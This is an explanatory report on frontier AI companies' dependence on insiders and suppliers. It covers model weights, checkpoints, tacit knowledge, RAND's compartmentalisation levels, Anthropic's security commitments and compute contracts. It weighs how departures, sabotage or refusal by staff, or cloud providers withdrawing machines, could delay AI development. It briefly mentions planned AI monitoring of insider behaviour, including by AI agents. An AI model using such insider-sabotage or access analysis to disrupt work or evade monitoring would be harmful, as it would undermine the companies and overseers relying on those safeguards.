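# How much AI companies depend on individual insiders: weights, code, data, compute and know-how, and what departures, sabotage and refusal can do to frontier development

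## What an AI company holds and how insiders could slow it

Frontier AI companies develop general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in existence. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies work with trained models, the code that produces them, the data that goes into them, computing power (compute) and the knowledge of their staff. An *insider* is anyone with authorised access to a company's systems or premises, including employees, contractors and the staff of cloud providers that run its rented machines.

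The people who build the models can also delay the work by leaving, sabotaging it or refusing to do it. How long the delay would last depends on what the company can restore, who else understands the work, and whether a rival is about to reach the same point anyway.

### How a model comes into being

Most companies at the frontier disclose little about how they build their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, lists this among the main gaps in the evidence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provides a fuller record. It documents six models and releases the data, code and intermediate states behind them. The largest model competes with strong open models but falls short mainly in expert-level science, so it does not represent the best closed systems. However, the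 steps in its development follow much the same order as those the Safety Report describes for the industry.

Developing a model starts with data. Companies run crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically; Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 names one called ClaudeBot. Raw pages are not much use, so developers remove duplicates and harmful material and put the rest into a standard form. The data released with K2-Horizon come to 21.6 terabytes and include about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of synthetic text, which is generated by software. A rival can crawl the same web but would find it harder to copy the choices about what to filter, what to generate and in what proportions to mix the results. The K2 Team says open releases disclose these data pipelines more rarely than any other part of development.

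Pre-training comes next and uses most of the compute. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the prediction. Those numbers are the *model weights*, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. K2-Horizon's largest model has about 379 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 758 gigabytes, which would fit on a single consumer hard disk. A company can copy its weights in an afternoon, but it cannot copy the hardware that produces them. According to the Safety Report, pre-training lasts weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent.

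During a training run, the software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), an account of training on the Aurora supercomputer, a checkpoint contains the weights, the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts them) and the step the run has reached. The Aurora team keeps two at a time, so that one is always valid. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps in a pre-training run of 450,000, so a restart from the latest one repeated at most about one part in 1,800 of the run. It copied completed checkpoints from its own cluster to Amazon's cloud storage. Training can continue even from an incomplete copy. Between two phases of pre-training, the K2 Team discarded the optimiser's state and carried on from the weights alone, after a warm-up of 1,000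 steps.

The files do not contain the judgement of the people who watch the training run. This is a form of *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that people have but have not written down, and often cannot. Sometimes the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, jumps during training, and the usual remedy is to restart from the latest checkpoint. In the pre-training of the K2 Team's largest model, the run went back further than that on 40 occasions, once by 4,217 steps, a little under 1% of the whole. In one episode the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18, and the spike kept recurring at almost the same place when the run resumed from a nearby checkpoint. Restarting from a point 3,500 steps earlier got past it. The problem returned about a thousand steps later, and the run restarted more than forty times from one checkpoint before going back a further 500 steps fixed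 it. By design, an engineer decides how far to go back in such cases.

Some of this know-how is eventually written down. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a routine that detects a spike, rolls the run back a short way and temporarily switches to a more stable way of training. DeepSeek also found that holding certain internal values between −10 and 10 kept training steady. That is an *algorithmic insight*, a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Someone who knows it can explain it in one sentence, though finding it may have taken many expensive experiments.

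Post-training then improves the model at particular kinds of work. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, merged them in a few minutes, and finished with a round of training on worked demonstrations. All this took 13.3 days of running time. The Safety Report describes the stage as moderately demanding in compute and highly demanding in labour, so a shortage of staff would probably slow it sooner than a shortage of chips. The code for all six models, covering every stage from cleaning data to scoring the results, fills 17 repositories. It records what the team did, but is a less complete record of why, or of what the team tried first and gave up.

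Developers test the model throughout this process and use the results to adjust the data and training. Anthropic, for example, tested its closed model Claude Opus 5 on software engineering, mathematics, long documents, computer use, health care and many other areas. To deploy a model, the developer combines it with filters, tools and an interface to make a product, and loads copies of the weights onto as many machines as its users require. It may also deploy the model for its own staff.

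### Hard to steal and hard to lose

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that building a large model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. The first line of defence it proposes is to limit access to the people who need it, for only as long as they need it.

This makes weights harder to steal but not harder to lose, and people often confuse the two. An asset is hard to steal when there are few copies and few people can reach them, but hard to lose when there are many copies and many people understand it. Anyone can download the published weights of K2-Horizon, so there is nothing left to steal, and no fire or resignation could remove them from the world. At the other extreme, if a company kept its only copy of a model in one vault and two people held the keys, the model would be hard to steal, but the company would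 struggle to reach it if both fell ill.

The tension between keeping backups and keeping secrets is manageable for files. Each backup is one more thing to guard, but an encrypted backup protects against loss and is unreadable to a thief, as long as the company keeps the key safe. The problem is harder for knowledge, because a company can't encrypt what its employees know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research institute RAND, treats *compartmentalisation* as the central principle for keeping methods secret. A company that compartmentalises divides its information so that each person can reach only the part they need for their work. But when fewer people hold a given part, losing one of them does the company more harm.

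*Key-person dependence* is the degree to which an organisation's output would fall if particular people left. Software engineers use a cruder measure, the *truck factor*, which is the smallest number of people whose loss would leave a project without anyone who knows most of its code. Writing things down, rotating staff and letting teams read each other's work all reduce key-person dependence, but they also give more people access to information worth stealing.

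Compute fits the contrast badly. Nobody can carry off a data centre, yet a company that rents one can lose the use of it.

Stealing weights also differs from destroying them, because someone who copies the file leaves the original in place and the company can go on training. The company loses its advantage over whoever now holds the copy, which may matter enormously, but the theft need not delay its own work. Evidence that an asset is easy to steal is therefore poor evidence that an insider could slow the company down.

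### Departure, sabotage and refusal

A *departure* removes a person's future work and whatever they knew and had not passed on. The company keeps its files and any knowledge that colleagues share, so a resignation can be anything from a nuisance to a crisis, depending on how much only that person knew. Departure is also the only form of withdrawal that regularly transfers knowledge to someone else, because the person may join a competitor and use what they remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a method is of little use to a recipient without the compute, data and talent to apply it, but a rival frontier company has all three.

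*Sabotage* is deliberate damage by an insider to a company's systems, data or work. The direct loss is whatever the company cannot restore, which may be close to nothing if it has good backups. The delay is often the greater harm, because staff have to notice the damage, work out when it began, go back to a state from before then, and check that the rest is sound. An engineer who deletes a directory by mistake has not committed sabotage, but the repair may look the same, so accidents are useful evidence about recovery from sabotage.

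*Refusal* means that staff openly decline to do some or all of their work, alone or together. They damage nothing and take nothing away, but the company cannot use their knowledge while the refusal lasts. Of the three, refusal is the easiest to reverse because staff can quickly resume work, and this gives both sides something to bargain over. The company can concede, wait or find others to do the work. It can also dismiss the staff who refuse, but then they leave and take their knowledge with them.

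### One run, one company, the whole frontier

"Slowing AI development" can mean delaying a single training run, a company, or the whole frontier. *Company delay* is how much later one company reaches a given capability, and *frontier delay* is how much later any company first reaches it.

Suppose a bakery burns a tray of loaves at five in the morning. The baker has time to bake another, so the shelves are full when the shop opens at eight. If the head baker quits and the shop shuts for a week, that is serious for the shop, but the town buys its bread from the bakery across the road. The town would go short only if something hit all its bakeries at once, such as a stoppage at the one mill that supplies them.

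Hardware often fails during large training runs. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware faults, cites figures for jobs on around 100,000 chips: a failure roughly every 18 minutes, about 10 minutes of downtime each time, and an average of nearly 17 minutes of work to repeat since the last checkpoint. Together these failures waste a great deal of expensive machine time, but each one delays a run of weeks or months by less than half an hour on average. Even a delay of several days may not set the company back if the next stage had to wait for something else anyway.

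Resignations can also delay a company without delaying its current training run. If the researchers planning next year's model resign, this year's run may finish on schedule, with no sign of the resignations in its logs. The delay to the company would appear only later.

A company's lead over its nearest competitor limits how much an upheaval at that company can delay the frontier. Suppose company A would reach some capability in March and company B in May. If an upheaval delays A by six months, to September, the frontier slips by only two months, because B still gets there in May. If some of A's people move to B and bring its date forward to April, the frontier delay shrinks to one month. An upheaval at B instead would not delay the frontier at all, because A would still get there in March.

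How much a setback at one leading company would delay the frontier therefore depends largely on how close its followers are. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also covers Kimi K3, a later open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and places it very near the frontier at its release. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second only to Claude Fable 5 on another. These results suggest that the delay would be very small.

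However, scores don't show how a follower reached its level. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The Safety Report notes that this cannot directly advance the frontier, because the stronger model has to exist first. To the extent that followers depend on the leader in this way, a delay to the leader would delay them too, and the frontier delay would be longer than the gap in scores suggests.

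### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on how long such delays would be. Security studies describe where weights, code and methods are kept and who can reach them, but their main concern is theft, which need not slow the victim. Company filings and contracts show who supplies the compute and on what terms, though not how quickly a company could move its work elsewhere. Models of research estimate the delay from a loss of staff, but the estimates depend heavily on quantities that nobody has measured well. Economists have studied other fields that suddenly lost experts, but few of those fields relied on computing power as AI research does. Case histories from AI companies are the most direct evidence, but they are few, the companies have reasons to keep quiet, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. AI companies also measure how much research AI systems now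 do, which bears on how far those systems could replace missing staff, but the companies choose the measures and assess the results themselves.

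## Security studies: where weights, code, data and methods are kept

The most detailed public research on where frontier companies keep their assets comes from people trying to prevent theft. Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024) laid the groundwork with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study that defines five levels of security, each meant to hold off a more capable class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. They advised companies to keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems and to authorise fewer people to access them. From the second level up, weights are kept only on servers, never on laptops.

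Companies can follow this advice because a model's weights are only a file. VentureBeat reported in late 2023 that Anthropic kept the weights of its model Claude in a single file of about a terabyte. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, said he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect that file.

Suppose a newer model has 1.05 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 2.1 terabytes, and the largest consumer hard disks could hold ten copies. Storage is so cheap that secrecy, rather than cost, limits the number of spares. A company that takes RAND's advice will keep far fewer than it could afford, but even a cautious company can keep a spare in a second building under different people's control, which is enough to survive the loss of the original.

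A leak of model weights need not delay the developer much. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, and the company released Llama 2 that July.

Code is harder to confine than weights because it is small, it changes every day, and engineers need copies on their own machines. This worries security staff, but it also gives the company spare copies it didn't have to plan for. The data files released with K2-Horizon are about ten times the size of the weights in the example above, so nobody carries them on a laptop. A company that lost its data could crawl much of the web again, but it would also have to repeat the filtering and pay again for any text it had generated. RAND's work is least informative about data, because its later study covers methods for cleaning data but not the datasets themselves.

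### Why insights are hard to contain

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the 2024 framework from weights to algorithmic insights, which include anything that improves pre-training, post-training or the running of finished models. Some are tricks a person could explain in a few sentences, and others are whole training systems that take tens of thousands of lines of code.

The same insight usually exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in the heads of the people who developed it, and staff will have discussed it in messages and put it on slides for managers. Securing the document doesn't protect what staff say about the recipe, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't try to match each type of insight with its own protection.

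The most valuable insights can also be brief. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, rests on a compact idea, and people at RAND's workshop said that something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The "Chinchilla" result, which changed how developers use their compute, fits in a sentence: with a fixed amount of compute, developers had often been building models too large and training them on too little data.

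Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as a problem, and it is one for secrecy, but it mostly helps a company worried about resignations. If forty colleagues can repeat an idea, the company will still have it after any one of them leaves. A complicated system that only three engineers understand is harder to steal but much easier to lose. Departures therefore most threaten know-how that is complex and narrowly shared, which is nearly the opposite of the know-how most exposed to theft. Knowledge of what does *not* work, which RAND's participants counted as part of an insight, is probably also vulnerable to departures, because finished code seldom records it.

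How long the loss would matter depends on how long the insight gives its owner an advantage, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its shelf life. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. When methods improve that fast, others may soon rediscover or surpass a lost insight. Some insights have a shelf life of only a few weeks, while others may last for years.

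Someone who steals weights can run the model at once but gains only that model, while someone who steals an insight needs the means to train a model but can use the insight in every later one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences between answers. Anyone who had obtained the method before publication could have made each of their own later models more useful.

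A company that somehow lost every copy of a model's weights but kept the recipe and the people could train the model again, at great expense and over weeks or months. If it kept the weights but lost the only people who understood the recipe, its customers might notice nothing, but the new team would have trouble building the next model because it would have to work out why the old team had done things as it had.

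### What twenty experts can establish

The study relies heavily on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets about which attacks were feasible for which attackers and which defences would help. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature. They later took comments from participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

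To set the five levels, the researchers compared how capable the experts thought each class of attacker was with how strong they thought the defences were. A large gap suggested that a level was too weak or stricter than necessary. The experts answered yes or no to each question, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, not necessarily that it was likely.

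RAND lists most of the experts under some branch of security and only one under AI research. They are well placed to judge how secrets escape from organisations, but less so to judge how long a training team would struggle without its two best people, which they were not asked to do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit the study to secrecy, and consider damage to systems or loss of access only where these affect secrecy. They do not try to measure the harm from any particular theft.

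The study gives an informed account of where knowledge tends to collect and what it would take to contain it, but it isn't an inspection of any company. To learn how many people at a given company could rebuild its latest training recipe, someone would have to check the access records on site and ask the staff what they understand.

### Five levels of compartmentalisation

Almost all the experts agreed that protecting insights requires compartmentalisation. In RAND's scheme, compartmentalisation starts at the second level and becomes stricter at each later level.

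| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the company divides its insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | It doesn't: any employee can read any team's work |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | By custom, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Named compartments, lists of authorised people and software that enforces the lists |
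| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Separate encryption keys for each compartment and few or no shared systems |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's help | Separate buildings and suppliers, and nobody works in two of the top compartments at once |

The defences begin to protect against a company's own staff only at the third level. An insider may have little money or skill as a spy but already has access that outsiders would have to work to get.

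Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company. One of its teams has found a training recipe that saves a great deal of compute. Dr Chen, on another team, is deciding which data to prepare next and needs to know how well the recipe works with different data mixtures.

With no precautions, an employee who needs part of another team's recipe asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. She saves a copy on her laptop. At level 1, the company has secured its accounts and keeps logs, but she can still read all of the other team's files. At level 2, she can't open those files, so she asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team, who sends her a summary of the part she needs.

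At level 3, the two teams have codenames, and their members have signed separate confidentiality agreements. Someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel. The channel records the transfer and raises an alert because the transfer is the first of its kind. At level 4, two people must approve the request. Dr Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her as the recipient, and her computer applies the same restrictions to anything she writes based on it.

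By level 5, a question that once took one message to one colleague involves at least four other people. She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so she sends her question to administrators who aren't cleared to see technical material. Two researchers prepare an answer inside a secure building, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it across by hand.

### The cost of dividing knowledge

RAND's experts disagreed most about whether the benefits of the strictest security measures justified the expense and disruption in a particular company. Both sides mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive and disruptive. Experts from the intelligence world mostly thought physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

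An experiment at Anthropic could settle part of this disagreement. *Previous goals* (2026), the company's archive of former safety targets from its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, describes a project to build a small prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and measure the effect on productivity. In May Anthropic postponed the first phase to September and said that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it was more positive, reporting in the roadmap itself (Anthropic, 2026) that it had built prototype environments, was running work in them to test how they affect productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on physical security. The update gives no figure for lost productivity, so it doesn't resolve the experts' disagreement.

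Compartmentalisation may also make a company more dependent on key people, an effect RAND did not try to estimate. One of its stated purposes is to reduce the number of people with complete knowledge of the company's most sensitive techniques, so fewer people can continue the work if someone leaves.

Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance that everyone who understands a method leaves that year is one in 100,000 if five people understand it, and one in 100 if only two do. A company with 50 such pairs has about a 40% chance of losing both people in at least one of them. In practice, colleagues sometimes leave together, so even a group of five offers less protection than this calculation suggests.

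Compartments need not leave a company dependent on a few people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company decide how many compartments to have and where to draw the boundaries, and a compartment of thirty people is unlikely to lose them all. Some of their measures would also help a company see where it depends on too few people. At level 3 it must record what its compartments are and who belongs to each, which shows where it is thinly staffed. At level 4 it must make people take holidays and rotate duties. This is meant to catch wrongdoing that surfaces when the usual person is away, but a holiday also shows whether anyone else can do the job.

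Strict compartments affect departure, sabotage and refusal differently. Someone who leaves can tell a rival less but may leave a larger gap. A saboteur can reach less of the company's work. Staff who refuse to work gain bargaining power, because the company can't simply bring in people from another team. At level 5, a replacement may need a government-style clearance, and people moving between compartments may have to serve a cooling-off period first.

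The rules might also drive people away, for example to rivals without such rules. Level 4 includes strict foreign travel policies, reviews of staff publications and a duty to report certain relationships. At level 5, researchers may have to live on site.

If the leading company keeps its methods secret, a setback there could also delay the frontier for longer, because rivals who can't copy those methods are likely to fall further behind.

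### What companies promise

Companies disclose more about their access rules than about how many people have access. Google DeepMind, for example, proposed a need-to-know rule for weights in 2025. In an October 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and its technology partner, Microsoft. That statement is three years old and does not give the number of people with access at either company.

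Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In October 2024 the company described non-binding plans for tighter security, some of which were already in place. Staff would have different levels of clearance, and the company would control access to training techniques as well as to weights. Researchers would get tools for working without direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed direct access would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. These plans resemble RAND's level 3 more than level 2, though plans are weaker evidence than a description of what a company does.

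The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI systems that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's fourth level. It also recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own while competitors do less. Anthropic's own commitment at that threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

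Those goals include keeping central records of all critical development work by January 2027, with AI systems searching them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI agents. By July 2027, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of the items on a list of security improvements. The public roadmap leaves out details that might help an attacker, but all full-time employees can read the complete version, so Anthropic evidently doesn't compartmentalise the plan itself.

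Comprehensive records could help with recovery as well as detection. A history of changes should help a company find out sooner when sabotage began. After a resignation, colleagues could use the records to see what the person had been working on, though perhaps not the reasons for that work.

Anthropic does not say in its roadmap or policy history how many people can access its weights. It plans to have outside experts review its Risk Reports, in which it assesses its models' dangers and its precautions against them. If a reviewer published how many people can access the weights and how many understand the training methods, that would be much better evidence of dependence on key people than any of these promises.

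Counting only employees would understate the number of insiders at an AI company, because contractors can also have access, though few people would think of a data labeller at another firm as an insider. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at companies that label its data had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Nobody took any weights.

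### Are cloud staff insiders?

The same question led to a public argument about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. In May 2025, Anthropic changed its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that its main security standard had to withstand. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

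A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, takes "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. On this reading, cloud providers' staff are outsiders, and Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from them. The post questions whether it could, because senior people at a cloud provider might be able to access machines holding the weights, particularly if colleagues agreed to ignore it.

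The first reply from Anthropic's side was that this threat fell outside the policy. The same defender later explained that "sophisticated insiders" meant people with *authorised* access to the weights. The critic thought that almost nobody at the cloud companies had such access. Under this definition, everyone there without it counted among the outsiders whose attacks Anthropic had promised to withstand. The defender accepted this and thought the protection was good enough, but admitted not knowing why the policy referred to the systems that process weights rather than to the weights themselves.

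A technician who services the machines but has no permission to see the weights may be an insider if the definition is based on access to the machines, but is an outsider if it requires authorised access to the weights. In the second case, the company's promise has to hold even against someone standing next to the hardware. The critic's reading of "insiders" is the more natural one. The definition fits the defender's first answer better than the later one.

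Much then depends on whether physical access to the hardware helps an attacker. Another participant pointed to Nitro, a system Amazon designed so that none of its staff, however senior, can read a customer's data. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. The critic replied that hardware has a poor record of resisting people with unlimited physical access, and that Anthropic's paper on what secure data centres would require implied that existing ones fell short. Both may be right, since a system can keep out an ordinary employee acting alone and still fail against a skilled team with unrestricted access to the building. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its goals, because it is now building some of its own.

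The argument also produced the closest thing to a public estimate of how many people have access to the weights, though both sides were only giving their impressions, and in the context of theft. The defender thought that Anthropic had more insiders than its partners did, and that the partners did not have thousands of people with authorised access. The critic guessed that hundreds of people in the world had both the opportunity and a motive to steal the weights, then said it might be only tens.

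People and companies can delay AI development without authorised access to the weights. Strong encryption can prevent a cloud provider's staff from reading a model, but it can't make them keep the machines running. A technician who can't steal the weights might still be able to interrupt a training run, and a cloud company could stop far more work by withdrawing its machines.

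## Filings and contracts: who supplies the computing power

A cloud company's contracts largely determine how easily it could withdraw its machines, and most AI companies keep these contracts private. Anthropic had to disclose much about its own before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before such a sale, on 26 October and added many of the missing figures in amendments in November.

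Anthropic rents or leases most of its computing power. As of the 10 November amendment, it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, and payments continue until 2045.

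The list of suppliers in the table below comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The minimum for Google is the higher figure from the 2 November amendment, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). TPUs are Google's own AI chips, and Trainium is Amazon's. A "serious breach" is one the supplier fails to fix.

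| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs, on lease | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | Only after a default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach |
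| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that never arrives |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After a serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Much of it if Lambda fails to secure a building in time |
| AMD | AMD | Probably over $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only after a serious breach |

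Most of these terms stop Anthropic from leaving its suppliers, but the terms that let a supplier leave matter more to a company worried about losing its machines. Broadcom can't end its leases unless there is a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which describes an earlier draft of the prospectus. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, competes with Anthropic through its own model, Grok. It has much more freedom to leave than Broadcom, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

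At full delivery, expected in December, the SpaceXAI deal will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered everything, and SpaceXAI accounts for over a third of that. It probably supplies a smaller share of the machines, because Anthropic pays a premium for capacity it can get quickly. Still, from early next year SpaceXAI, a competitor, will be able to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's compute with three months' notice.

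Signed contracts also don't guarantee computing power. Infobae reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments are subject to termination rights or to unmet conditions, such as financing, buildings and permits. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments outside the total, under contracts that fix no dollar amount. OpenAI has already faced this problem. Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* reports that in September 2026 Oracle, one of OpenAI's suppliers, cited force majeure, a legal ground for not performing a contract when outside events interfere, over a planned campus in New Mexico. Environmental groups had objected, and regulatory setbacks had made it hard to secure power.

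Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for much of its compute even if its own work stops, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If resignations held back the next model and customers moved to a rival, Anthropic's revenue would fall but most of its bills would not. It could bear that for some time, because at the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owes on these commitments over the following year, and the share sale has since brought in more.

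### Suppliers that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their cloud customers while developing models that compete with it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through them, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Selling Claude lets them see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) notes that this knowledge could influence how they allocate scarce machines. In the draft that CNA describes, Anthropic told investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

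Amazon and Google would have a lot to lose by cutting Anthropic off. At the price of the share sale, each owned more than $100 billion of the company, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Each also expects at least $110 billion from Anthropic over the coming years. SpaceX has less at stake. It was not among the six partners that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public sale, though it would give up $3.1 billion a month by cutting Anthropic off, unless it had a better use for the chips.

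If SpaceXAI took its chips back, it would probably use them to train and run Grok. Anthropic would fall behind, possibly by a long time, but the frontier might slip only a little, or not at all if SpaceXAI used the chips well. A fire that destroyed the chips would be worse for the frontier because no company could use them.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI also depends on other companies for compute, but outsiders know less about the terms because its filing for a share sale is confidential. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the sale won't happen this year. By October 2025, OpenAI had announced a five-year, $300 billion deal with Oracle and deals for 10 gigawatts of capacity with Nvidia and six with AMD, in addition to its older partnership with Microsoft, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). The industry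 measures large data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Having several suppliers protects OpenAI if one fails, but announced capacity can arrive late, as the New Mexico site shows.

Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so no cloud company can cut off its computing power. Within the contracts it has signed, it can also decide how many new machines to keep and how many to offer to customers such as Anthropic. The technicians who maintain the hardware mostly work for Google or its contractors. A dispute with them would be Google's to resolve, whereas Anthropic could lose machines because of a dispute among people at another company.

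xAI built its own sites too, and as SpaceXAI it now rents out part of what it has. This gives it an unusual kind of reserve. If it lost a data centre, it could give Anthropic notice and use the chips that Anthropic had been renting. An accident at SpaceXAI might then delay Anthropic more than SpaceXAI.

Anthropic is moving partway towards the same independence. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself, while outside partners provide the land and power and run the buildings day to day. The plan should make Anthropic less dependent on its rivals, but outside staff will still work in the buildings, and Anthropic will rely on more companies to deliver on time.

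None of these companies makes its own chips from start to finish. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their advanced AI chips, and Anthropic lists its dependence on TSMC among its risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A long stoppage at TSMC would affect every leading company at once. It would slow expansion first, because the companies could keep using the chips they already had.

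### Moving work between suppliers

Having eight suppliers may be less safe than it looks, because they don't all offer the same thing. Anthropic uses Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors. According to UA.News, it has built its own software layer to divide work among them, which it says lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

Without such software, moving would be slow. Programs for training and running models contain low-level routines that multiply large tables of numbers or pass results between chips, and engineers tune these routines to a particular type of chip. Code that runs quickly on a TPU may run slowly on an Nvidia chip, or not at all, until someone rewrites the routines and checks that the new version gives sound results. Anthropic has already done much of this work, so it could move more easily than a company that has used only one type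 of chip.

Lenders also have to consider how easily one AI chip can replace another. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company to buy TPUs from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said that TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia chips, because fewer users can work with them. Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stops paying.

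Anthropic's flexibility also depends on the engineers who maintain its software. If only a few people understood the code for one type of chip, their resignation could leave the company paying for machines it couldn't use well. Replacing the hardware wouldn't help, because the company would have lost the engineers' tacit knowledge.

The location of chips matters as well as their type. In a large training run, thousands of chips each do part of one calculation and combine their results, over and over. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so engineers want them close together with very fast connections. Ten thousand chips in one building are much more useful for a single run than a thousand in each of ten distant buildings. Serving customers is easier to spread across sites, because a small group of chips can answer a request on its own.

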